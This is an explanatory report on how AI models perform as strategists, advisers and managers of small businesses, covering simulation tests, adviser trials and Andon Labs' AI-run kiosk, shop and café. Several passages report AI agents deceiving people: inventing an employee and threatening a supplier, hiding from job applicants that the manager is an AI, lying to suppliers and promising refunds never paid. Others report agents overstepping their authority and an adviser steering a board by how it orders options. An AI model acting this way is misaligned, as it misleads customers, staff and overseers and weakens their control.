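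This conclusion depends a good deal on the scoring, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose a cautious model scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology, while a balanced one scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the balanced model wins by 0.57 to 0.43. If profit counts for more than about 54 per cent and the other two measures share the rest equally, the cautious model wins. Equal weights also favour growth more than they appear to, because total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology largely reward the same thing. The two had a correlation of 0.76 across the models' runs.

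Neither the models nor the students were told which result to pursue, so a model that aimed for profit made a defensible choice, although many shareholders would object to a company with no future after year eight. The students had a hint, since their course covered how new technologies displace old ones. They also played at home, and some may have used AI despite being told not to.

When the researchers told the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly. This counts against the idea that they had simply misunderstood the goal. But o3-mini did much worse under the same instruction, spending so heavily on the new technology that the existing business lost money and the board fired it earlier than before. A firm that writes a growth target into an AI's instructions could get the same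 result.

The rules on firing also affected the ranking. In the main test, a bad sales forecast could get the player fired and end the game. Allen and McDonald repeated the test in a mode where the player can't be fired. GPT-5 and o3 still made high profits and sold little of the new technology. But GPT-5.2, which the researchers ran in this mode in December 2025, came first, and o3-mini, the top model in the main test, dropped noticeably. Its earlier success had often come from careful pricing that kept it from being fired, with very little investment in supercapacitors.

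### Why good forecasters ran the company badly

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the Kickstarter tournament but fell below the student average in the battery game. GPT-5 also did well in the tournament and badly in the game. Models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, tended to predict Kickstarter results better. In the battery game, higher scores on a test of PhD-level science went with better results only up to the models of early 2025. Among later models, higher scores went with worse results.

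One difference is that a Kickstarter forecast does not affect how much the project raises, and a mistake about one pair of projects does not affect the next. At the battery company, the choices of the first three years determine what is possible in the sixth. A player who skipped research early on cannot go back and do it when the old batteries stop selling.

Research with a delayed payoff is especially easy to misjudge one year at a time. Suppose the new technology needs $5 million of research in each of the first four years and then earns $15 million in each of the last four. The programme costs $20 million and earns $60 million, but each of the first four years, considered alone, costs $5 million and earns nothing. A player who tries each year to maximise that year's results will never start. The default prompt asked for decisions "for the upcoming year", which may have encouraged this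 approach. GPT-5's negative comments about long delays are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

The goals differed too. The Kickstarter prompt asked which project would raise more money and listed six factors to consider. Someone had already chosen the options and the measure of success. At the battery company, the model had to decide how much profit to give up now for growth later, and the researchers scored it on a balance they had not described. A real chief executive is in much the same position, and on Simon's account, more computing power helps least with this part of the job.

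The two tests differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters most. A useful experiment would have the same model predict how supercapacitor sales would respond to several years of research, then run the simulated company. If it predicted the growth but still didn't invest, the fault would lie in its planning or its interpretation of the goal. If it failed to predict the growth, it would be worse at forecasting technology than gadgets. In the first case, the coffee-machine maker could give the AI a longer horizon and an explicit trade-off between profit and growth. In the second, it would need to give the AI better information about the market before letting it influence the budget for Brazil.

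## Managers deciding with AI advice: the Aristotle trial

The coffee-machine maker could also use AI as an adviser and leave the decision about Brazil to a manager. This seems safer than letting an AI run the company, but only if the manager can tell good advice from bad. In a trial with 976 managers, two kinds of AI adviser made them more confident in their plans, but only one improved the average plan.

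### How Aristotle works

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) describe Aristotle, an AI adviser they built at Bocconi University in Milan. It follows the theory-based view of strategy, which Teppo Felin helped develop, though he doubts that AI can do strategy. This view treats a strategy as a theory about cause and effect, such as that software for predicting demand will stop restaurants from over-ordering, which will cut waste and raise their profits. Any link in the chain could be false, so a manager should test the doubtful ones before spending much money.

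The full system has ten assistants, each an LLM with its own instructions, and a program that sends every request to the right one. Two assistants help the user define the problem. Four help develop a theory by proposing options, drawing diagrams of causes, coaching the user and checking the logic. The last four help the user put probabilities on the causal links, estimate what the theory is worth, test its assumptions and compare it with rival theories. For Brazil, the system might turn "should we go?" into the theory that cafés will pay more for a machine that a local dealer can repair within a day. It could then suggest a trial with twenty cafés in São Paulo.

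Camuffo and colleagues tested a much smaller version, with one assistant to direct requests, one to propose theories and one to coach. It could not help users define the problem or test their theories. The researchers deliberately made the test hard to pass, using a stripped-down system, a fairly simple problem and participants recruited online, so that any benefit they found would be worth pursuing. The drawback is that a failure reveals little about the full system.

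### The trial and its results

Camuffo and colleagues ran the trial in December 2024. They recruited 1,349 people through Prolific, which pays members of the public to take part in research, and dropped 373 for careless or inconsistent answers. The rest had four years of management experience on average, so few were senior executives.

All participants watched a three-minute video about the theory-based method. Without AI, they then wrote a plan of at least 250 words for a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. They were then randomly assigned to revise the plan alone, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, or with Aristotle, which also ran on GPT-4o. Both chat windows carried the name Aristotle, so the label could not affect the results.

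Two experts in strategy and entrepreneurship scored the quality of all 1,952 plans from 1 to 5, before and after revision, without knowing who had used AI. Two newer LLMs also scored the plans, but their whole-number scores agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, so the experts' ratings deserve more weight.

The table shows how much more each group's results changed than those of similar people who revised alone. An asterisk marks a difference that chance alone would produce less than 5 per cent of the time.

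| Participants and adviser | Own estimate of success (points) | Confidence (1–7) | Quality, rated by experts (1–5) | Experts' estimate of success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 976, GPT-4o chat | +1.7 | +0.21* | +0.26* | +6.2* |
| All 976, Aristotle | +3.3* | +0.23* | −0.03 | −0.9 |
| 184 with ten or more years in management, GPT-4o chat | +0.8 | +0.23 | +0.20 | +6.2 |
| The same 184, Aristotle | +4.0 | +0.39* | +0.42* | +5.2 |
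| 113 with PhDs, GPT-4o chat | +4.7* | +0.12 | +0.55 | +15.9* |
| The same 113, Aristotle | +8.4* | −0.06 | +0.16 | +5.0 |

Revising a plan without AI raised people's estimate of its success by about 5 points, and using either adviser raised it further. The extra confidence had some basis for people using GPT-4o, because the experts thought their plans had improved by about a quarter of a point. People using Aristotle grew at least as confident, but their plans were on average no better than those of people who had worked alone.

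This is a problem for anyone who supervises managers, because a manager's confidence is one of the few signals a board has. Suppose a board funds any plan that its author gives at least a 70 per cent chance of success. A manager who starts at 64 per cent would typically reach 69 after revising alone and 72 after revising with Aristotle. The board would fund the plan because the manager had used Aristotle, even though Aristotle had not improved the plan.

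Managers with at least ten years' experience did produce better plans with Aristotle. According to the abstract, they improved "without confidence inflation", but in the paper's results their confidence rose by more than the average participant's. The evidence that Aristotle suits experienced managers is thin. Their gain in quality is only just statistically significant, and the difference between the gains of 0.42 with Aristotle and 0.20 with the ordinary chat could easily be due to chance. If the gain with Aristotle is real, a rough calculation implies that it made less experienced managers' plans about 0.14 points worse.

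The participants with PhDs raised their estimates of success most, by 8.4 points with Aristotle, but their plans did not reliably improve. The way they used Aristotle may explain this. With it, 64 per cent of them sent only one message, compared with 34 per cent of those using the ordinary chat, and about a third of their messages asked it to do the whole task. Experienced managers more often asked it to criticise or refine what they had written. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the PhDs may have trusted Aristotle because it used the causal language they were used to. However, the experts thought the PhDs' plans much more likely to succeed after they had used the ordinary chat, so education alone did not make AI advice useless.

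Nobody built these start-ups, so any claim of overconfidence rests on the opinions of two experts. Participants also had to spend only two minutes on the revision, and those who used the AI sent about two messages on average. A manager with several weeks to decide and a career at stake might question the advice more closely. The AEA RCT Registry lists a follow-up trial of Aristotle, planned with 300 participants, in which managers face a decision about an acquisition.

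### Advice compared with actual outcomes

In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026) showed 348 people with experience of strategic decisions the Kickstarter videos of two start-ups from 2023, whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Participants listed the pros and cons of each start-up and chose the one they expected to do better. Vitaloop, which made a water bottle with a filter, had raised its money, delivered on time and gone on to sell through shops. Tidee, which made a charging and storage device for power sockets, had failed at all three. About half the participants had only three minutes per start-up, and some in each group had a chatbot based on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

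| | Chose the right start-up | Categories considered (out of 20) | Sense of ownership (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit, no AI | 62% | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| No time limit, AI | 66% | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| Time limit, no AI | 54% | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Time limit, AI | 65% | 4.2 | 4.5 |

People with the chatbot considered a wider range of points, such as costs and competitors, while those without it thought mostly about customers. The chatbot users did not make significantly better choices. They also reported more information overload, remembered fewer of the points they had thought of themselves, and felt less ownership of the analysis and the decision. A manager who doesn't feel that the reasoning is hers may find it harder to defend the decision to a board, or to notice when its assumptions stop being true. But she may find it easier to abandon a failing plan.

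The study was too small to show that the chatbot made no difference. With the groups combined, 65 per cent of people with the chatbot chose correctly and 58 per cent without it, a gap of 8 points with a margin of error of about 10. When Kanis and colleagues repeated the task with a milk frother and an electric wagon, the chatbot improved choices under time pressure. But they excluded 37 per cent of the people who had both the chatbot and the time limit, many more than in the other groups. With those people included, the share of correct choices in that group falls to 61 per cent.

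In another experiment, more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and predicted where it would go. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that those who consulted ChatGPT made less accurate forecasts than those who discussed the question with their peers, and were more optimistic and overconfident. Biases in LLMs' own forecasts may explain part of this. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs' forecasts extend recent trends in share prices for too long, are too optimistic and give ranges that are too narrow. Nvidia's price had risen steeply, so ChatGPT may have projected that rise too far ahead.

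The accuracy result depends on one share over one period. If Nvidia's share price had jumped, the ChatGPT users would have looked wise. The comparison group had talked to colleagues, so the gap may be due as much to colleagues' doubts as to optimism in ChatGPT's answers. In either case, managers who consult a chatbot instead of holding a meeting don't hear those doubts.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) is one of the oldest of these trials and the only one to measure business results. It studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and gave a randomly chosen group an adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Over five months, the adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. The published version reports that entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the adviser, while those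 who had been doing well may have gained over 15 per cent. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it.

In both the Kenyan study and the Aristotle trial, people who could already judge a business plan got more from the advice. If this holds generally, an AI adviser is least useful to the firms most tempted to rely on it, such as a coffee-machine maker that knows nothing about Brazil. But chatting with GPT-4o helped managers in general, so expertise is not always needed to benefit.

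Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these trials. They should help people who follow them blindly, because more of their suggestions will be good. They could also make the remaining mistakes harder to catch, since a manager who has seen fifty sound recommendations has little reason to check the next one.

### How advice becomes control

An adviser can influence a decision without recommending anything, by defining the problem, choosing the options and putting them in order. In the start-up experiment, for example, Kanis and colleagues instructed the chatbot to answer any request for pros and cons with one of each for ten categories, such as market size and funding, and to give every point a weight from 0 to 7. They then used the same ten categories to measure how widely people had thought, so some of the increase from 4.1 categories to 9.4 probably reflects people copying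 the chatbot's list.

The list was not much help in choosing between the start-ups either. In a sample answer that Kanis and colleagues published, the weights for Tidee, the start-up that failed, add up to 57 for the pros and 56 for the cons. Requiring equal numbers of pros and cons will make most ventures look evenly balanced. The model might have predicted the winner if asked, as other models did in the Kickstarter tournament, but it was instructed to list pros and cons instead.

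The order of the options matters most to a manager who satisfices, meaning one who takes the first option that is good enough. Suppose an AI has four plans for Brazil, and the board would accept any plan it rates at 70 or more out of 100.

| Plan | Value to the board |
|---|---|
| Build a plant | 90 |
| Form a partnership with a local firm | 75 |
| Export from Germany | 72 |
| Buy a Brazilian rival | 50 |

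A board that considers the plans one at a time and takes the first acceptable one will choose whichever of the top three it sees first. The AI adviser can therefore get the board to export from Germany by presenting that plan first, which leaves the board 18 points worse off, without saying anything false. The board votes on everything but uses its veto only against buying the rival, so the AI has most of the real authority.

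Some evidence suggests that LLMs order options consistently. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that LLMs repeatedly ranked AI first when asked for recommendations in several fields. If the coffee-machine maker asks an LLM where to spend its research budget, the LLM may list an AI-controlled coffee machine ahead of a better grinder.

Advisers also frame problems through comparisons. An adviser who tells the board that Brazil is like Mexico, where the firm did well, suggests that it would do well in Brazil too. Prothit Sen, Maciej Workiewicz and Phanish Puranam tested how well LLMs and people draw such comparisons. Technology and Innovation Management's *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue* (2026) summarises their result: LLMs were better than people at finding possible analogies, but not at matching them to the problem. A manager could therefore let an AI collect the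 analogies and choose among them herself.

Human consultants and assistants frame problems too, as Simon's account of premises predicts. Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, a strategy director at Serviceplan Group, argues in the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) that AI changes the incentives. A plausible framing now takes almost no effort to produce, but evaluating it takes as much work as before, so considering other framings begins to look like a waste of time. A manager may test three options rigorously without asking whether those were the right options to consider.

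Dobra-Kiel's article is an opinion piece and does not test this claim. AI's speed could also have the opposite effect, because a manager can ask for five different definitions of the problem in a minute. Dobra-Kiel doubts that this would help much, since AI is less reliable at exposing the assumptions behind a definition than at producing options within it. Researchers could settle part of the dispute by giving managers the same plans in different orders, or by asking some managers to define the problem before they see the AI's version.

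### Whether rival firms get the same advice

If competitors consult the same models, a bias in the advice could spread through an industry. Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina tested seven models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations. The models had to choose between two answers to a business dilemma, such as whether to prioritise long-term or short-term growth, or whether to use technology to replace workers or help them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*). They mostly chose the same fashionable answer whatever the situation, and rewording the question often made little difference. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a detailed description of the company reduced the bias only modestly.

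Giving the same answer every time can be right. If the long term is the right priority for 80 per cent of companies, a model that knows little about a particular company should recommend it every time. The models' weak response to company details is more worrying, because firms pay advisers to consider those details. To show that the advice was bad, however, the researchers would need cases in which the right answer is known and differs between firms. Levina, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, compares the models to a new MBA graduate who repeats what is popular, which suggests that firms had a version of this problem before AI.

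Changing vendors may not help much, because models from different companies gave very similar answers to open-ended questions in a study covered by The Decoder. The similarity was 82 per cent between DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen, two Chinese models from around the start of 2025, and 81 per cent between two models from different continents.

Similar wording does not prove similar ideas, though. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared programs submitted to Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The code had become more alike in its wording, but Burtch found no sign that contestants' approaches had. Kaggle contestants can see from their scores when an unusual approach works, while strategists usually have no such measure. In the start-up experiment, the chatbot even seemed to make people's views less alike. However, people who listed more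 categories also tended to score as further from the average, so some of the spread may only reflect differences in how much of the chatbot's list they copied.

None of this research compares the decisions of real competitors, so it is unclear how often firms choose the same strategy because of AI. To see the possible harm, suppose five coffee-machine makers each have a 30 per cent chance of misjudging the Brazilian market. If their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong about 0.2 per cent of the time. If they all follow the same recommendation, all five will be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and a bank that has lent to all of them will be in trouble. Even good advice loses value when everyone takes it, because five new plants in Brazil will drive down the price of coffee machines.

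Firms can get more varied ideas from AI. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas for new products were less varied than people's, but that using newer models or combining several vendors' models increased the variety. Asking for 1,000 ideas instead of 100 produced almost as wide a range as people did, but reading that many ideas takes staff time. Having people identify customers' unmet needs and asking the AI only for solutions also worked particularly well. The coffee-machine maker could send its sales staff to talk to Brazilian café owners before anyone asks an AI for a plan, which would also stop the AI from defining the problem.

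## A kiosk, a shop and a café run by AI agents

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, puts them in charge of small businesses with real money and real customers. Unlike an adviser's mistakes, theirs can lose money without anyone else acting on them. The agents have run a kiosk in an office since 2025, and a shop and a café since spring 2026. The kiosk lost money at first but later mostly made money. The shop had not made a profit by September 2026, nor had the café by November.

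### Project Vend's first month

In spring 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set up a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed them, and the staff called it Claudius. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on this first phase, reprints part of the agent's instructions. According to these, Claudius owned a vending machine, its task was to make profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

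Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers over Slack, a workplace messaging program. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's history was longer than the model could process at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so its emails never reached real suppliers.

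Claudius was good at finding products. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers. Its commercial judgement was much worse. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it asked customers to pay into an account it had made up.

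Claudius's biggest loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and other people then wanted metal cubes too. Claudius bought a lot of them and offered them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without doing any research. It also gave discount codes to people who argued for them. One employee asked why it offered a 25 per cent staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced an end to the codes, but was offering them again within days. A discount for nearly every customer is effectively a price cut, and taking 25 per cent off an item bought for $8 and priced at $10 turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss.

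On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It stopped only after noticing that it was April Fool's Day and inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team had explained the whole thing as a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. In the economic theory of delegation, delegates mislead their principals when they gain by it, but Claudius had nothing to gain, so better incentives would not have helped.

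Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought that better tools and stronger models could fix most of the faults. It continued the experiment to find out.

### An AI chief executive

Anthropic published a second report, also called *Project Vend*, in December 2025. By then Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced the original model. Claudius had a database of customers and orders, a stock system that always displayed what it had paid for each item, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It could collect payment before ordering, which protected it from customers who changed their minds. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person had to check each purchase. Another agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods.

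The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Clothius even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts. The boss was an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of items given away halved.

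But when Claudius asked to be lenient with a customer, Cash approved about eight requests for each one it refused. It refused more than a hundred, so it must have approved more than 800. Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits, which cost a shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it.

Suppose a shop sells everything for $20 and typically grants 100 discounts of 25 per cent and ten refunds a month. The discounts cost it $500 and the refunds $200. If it then cuts the number of discounts by 80 per cent and triples the number of refunds, the discounts cost $100 and the refunds $600, so the total is still $700. A manager who tracked only the number of discounts would think the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic suspects that the real business started making money in spite of Cash.

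The two agents also distracted each other. Staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Cash had spent the night exchanging ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped this.

### Why procedures helped more than a boss

Anthropic considers making Claudius follow procedures one of its most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time before replying. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic.

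The procedure supplied a fact that Claudius lacked, while Cash supplied mainly a second opinion from the same model, with many of the same blind spots. The chance that a bad decision gets past both agents is

$$P(\text{Claudius errs}) \times P(\text{Cash errs} \mid \text{Claudius errs}),$$

and the second factor is high if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose customers make 100 unwise requests and Claudius wants to grant 30 of them. If Cash also misjudged 30 per cent of unwise requests, but its mistakes had nothing to do with Claudius's, only nine would get through. If it approved eight out of nine, as it did with the requests it actually received, about 27 would get through. This probably exaggerates the problem, since some of the 800 approvals must have been reasonable.

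Both agents failed to notice that a proposed onion contract was illegal. A product engineer had suggested a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, under which one side would pay the other the difference if the market price moved. A colleague then told the agents that a 1958 American law bans this kind of contract, and Cash cancelled it. A rule requiring a lawyer to review every new type of contract would have caught the problem even though neither agent knew the law.

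In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Cash had formal authority over leniency while Claudius kept most of the real authority. Deferring to a subordinate makes sense when the subordinate is better informed, but Claudius was often badly informed, and Cash had no obvious way to tell when.

Claudius was also easily confused about who had authority. When the staff voted on a name for the new chief executive, one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". At the end of the vote, Claudius announced that a staff member called Mihir was now the actual head of the business, and the organisers had to step in to restore Cash. Claudius also tried to hire an employee to guard the fridge against thieves, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. This confusion is more dangerous than a bad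 discount, because anyone who can pass as the agent's boss gains control of everything the agent is allowed to do.

The evidence that procedures helped is only suggestive, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months and its staff had begun to tire of haggling. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Anthropic also tried only one kind of AI boss. An agent built on another company's model might miss different mistakes, and one given the costs behind each request might refuse more requests. Ordinary software would prevent some mistakes more reliably than any boss, because customers can't persuade a till to sell below cost if it is programmed to reject those prices.

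The improvements also relied on fairly friendly customers. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the machine there went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs decided that vending machines had become too easy for the best models. For its next experiment, it signed a three-year lease on a shop and gave the shop to an AI "to do whatever it wanted with it", according to its launch post, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. Andon Market opened in April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. Its manager is Luna, an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

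Luna got a company credit card, a budget of $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. SFist (2026) reported that Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, did not expect a profit. Luna predicted one within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

Luna largely chose what kind of business to run. It designed the brand, commissioned a mural, set the prices and opening hours, hired the staff and stocked candles, prints, games and books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns about the dangers of AI. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) says such a boutique would not stand out in the district if a person ran it. That fits Felin's argument that AI reproduces common patterns, although many human shopkeepers also open ordinary boutiques.

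People had to sign the lease, deal with permits and formally employ the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay, because these tasks need a legal person (Fortune, 2026). Petersson told *USA Today* that Luna otherwise had full autonomy, but Moneywise adds that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases. In Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it meets broken tools, missing capabilities or "strategic uncertainties". If that is accurate, Luna refers at least some strategic questions to the Board. But an agent's description of its own work is weak evidence, and the readers Luna was answering had asked for logs.

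Luna's mistakes resembled Claudius's. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares out in the shop. It tried to hire a painter who lived in Afghanistan. It lost track of the staff rota just as the shop opened and had to email every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

Luna also did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that mentioning this in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". The Stockholm café's agent, by contrast, stated in the first line of its advertisement for a barista that an AI was doing the hiring, and about 30 people applied. This suggests that Luna's secrecy gained the shop little, although the jobs and cities differ. Agents in Andon Labs' vending simulations had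 been more deceptive, promising customers refunds that they never paid and lying to suppliers about rivals' prices, according to Daily Sabah.

John Torous and Jill Noorily, of a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, visited the shop in June and tried to buy two mugs. Customers order by speaking to Luna on a wired telephone, but Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop had no permission to accept cash or a card. The purchase took about two weeks of emails and failed payment links, and the mugs arrived broken. A better model might have answered the emails, but the simplest remedy was to let the employee accept payment.

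By August the shop had made some sales but no profit, and a visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers there in September. The staff seemed content, and one told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and described his manager as "a damn near non-entity".

### The August 2026 dismissal

On 13 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, apparently the first time an LLM had done so. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier. It had given warnings and arranged extra training, but then lost track of the policy and took no further action until the dismissal.

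Someone at Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules, then to consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that this person told Luna about the earlier warnings. Luna first recommended a formal warning, then dismissal after more prompting. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

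Andon Labs was the legal employer, so it had the right to decide throughout. It also had much of the real authority, since its staff raised the question, supplied part of the evidence and kept asking after Luna had given a milder answer. Asking an employee's manager whether the employee is "still a good fit" suggests a particular answer, and these models readily give way to the people they talk to, as Claudius had. Andon Labs could have checked for this influence by giving the same record to several fresh copies of the model, asking each a neutral question and counting how many chose dismissal.

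Petersson thinks a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, so the case doesn't show that AI managers are harsher. He is probably right about this employee. But forgetting is a poor basis for leniency, because staff can't tell whether the manager has forgiven their lateness or will raise it again in three months. The case also suggests that an employer who wants to dismiss someone could keep asking an AI manager until it agrees, then present the dismissal as the software's impartial judgement. A record of the agent's first answer and every later question would expose this. Outsiders learned of the prompting in Luna's case from the conversation logs.

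The announcement alarmed some workers' advocates, and by December KQED was interviewing the shop's staff about the aftermath for *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*.

### The Stockholm café

After Andon Labs had premises in Stockholm, it gave the lease and some starting capital to Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop*. The company told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed.

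The preparations went well. Mona turned the lease into a prioritised list of tasks, including a $13,000 deposit with a deadline. It arranged electricity, an internet connection and permits for handling food and putting tables outside, and it hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports Andon Labs' figure of more than $4,000 in revenue for the first fourteen days. Mona had also made two unusual deals. A customer paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the $4,000 includes those deals, they made up nearly a third of it, and a café without a famous AI manager might not have attracted them.

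Mona made poor purchasing decisions. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas began displaying such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

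In May, PBS reported that the café had taken more than $5,700 since opening in mid-April, but that Mona seemed to be struggling to make a profit. Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two managed the business. In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the barista Kajetan Grzelczak described the earlier Mona as relaxed and open to ideas, whereas the new one counted the stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. Mona now supervised people more closely but still kept poor track of what was happening in the café. On the day of the reporter's visit in June, there were no cinnamon buns to sell because Mona had not ordered any. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for five o'clock on a Sunday morning, when the driver could not get in.

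A screen in the café showed a balance of 18,486 kronor, down 94 per cent since 15 March from an initial 300,000 (about $28,000). The fall may make trading look worse than it was. If the balance counts the $13,000 deposit as money spent, the deposit accounts for about half of the fall, and Andon Labs could eventually get it back.

The November figures are harder to excuse. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the café's revenue did not exceed the cost of Mona's tokens, the small units of text for which AI companies charge. At an assumed $6 each, ten purchases would bring in $60, compared with an average of nearly $300 a day in the first fortnight. The café shows that an agent's cost can stay high when sales collapse, because the agent uses tokens to count stock and message staff whether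 or not anyone buys coffee. A human manager's salary would also have used up the café's November revenue, so these figures don't show that AI management costs more.

These results don't show whether Gemini or GPT-5.5 is the better manager, because Gemini was in charge for the opening weeks, when curiosity and press coverage brought people in, and GPT-5.5 took over later. Andon Labs would learn more by switching between the models every week or two.

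### Which decisions the agents made

The agents mostly did daily management, and people made many of the choices that would have been hard to reverse. The table separates the two.

| Decision | Strategic? | Who held the right to decide | Who supplied the alternatives | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kiosk:** opening it and expanding to other cities | Yes, on a tiny scale | Anthropic | Anthropic and its staff | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
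| **Kiosk:** selling metal cubes | No, it was easy to stop | Claudius, with a human check on purchases | Customers | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| **Kiosk:** discounts and refunds | No | Claudius, later Seymour Cash | Customers and Claudius | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| **Shop:** the three-year lease | Yes | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| **Shop:** concept, brand and range of goods | Yes | Luna, with human approval of large purchases | Luna | Andon Labs |
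| **Shop:** the dismissal | No, though serious for the employee | Andon Labs | Luna and the person prompting it | The employee |
| **Café:** location and type of business | Yes | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| **Café:** menu, suppliers and hiring | Partly | Mona | Mona, with suggestions from the baristas | Andon Labs |

The agents were mostly bounded operators on the delegation ladder, despite the publicity about AI chief executives. Luna came closest to the top tier when it decided what kind of shop to open. That decision is also the hardest to evaluate. The staff discovered within days that the eggs were a mistake, but after five months of weak sales nobody could tell whether Luna had chosen the wrong goods, set the wrong prices or been given a shop on the wrong street.

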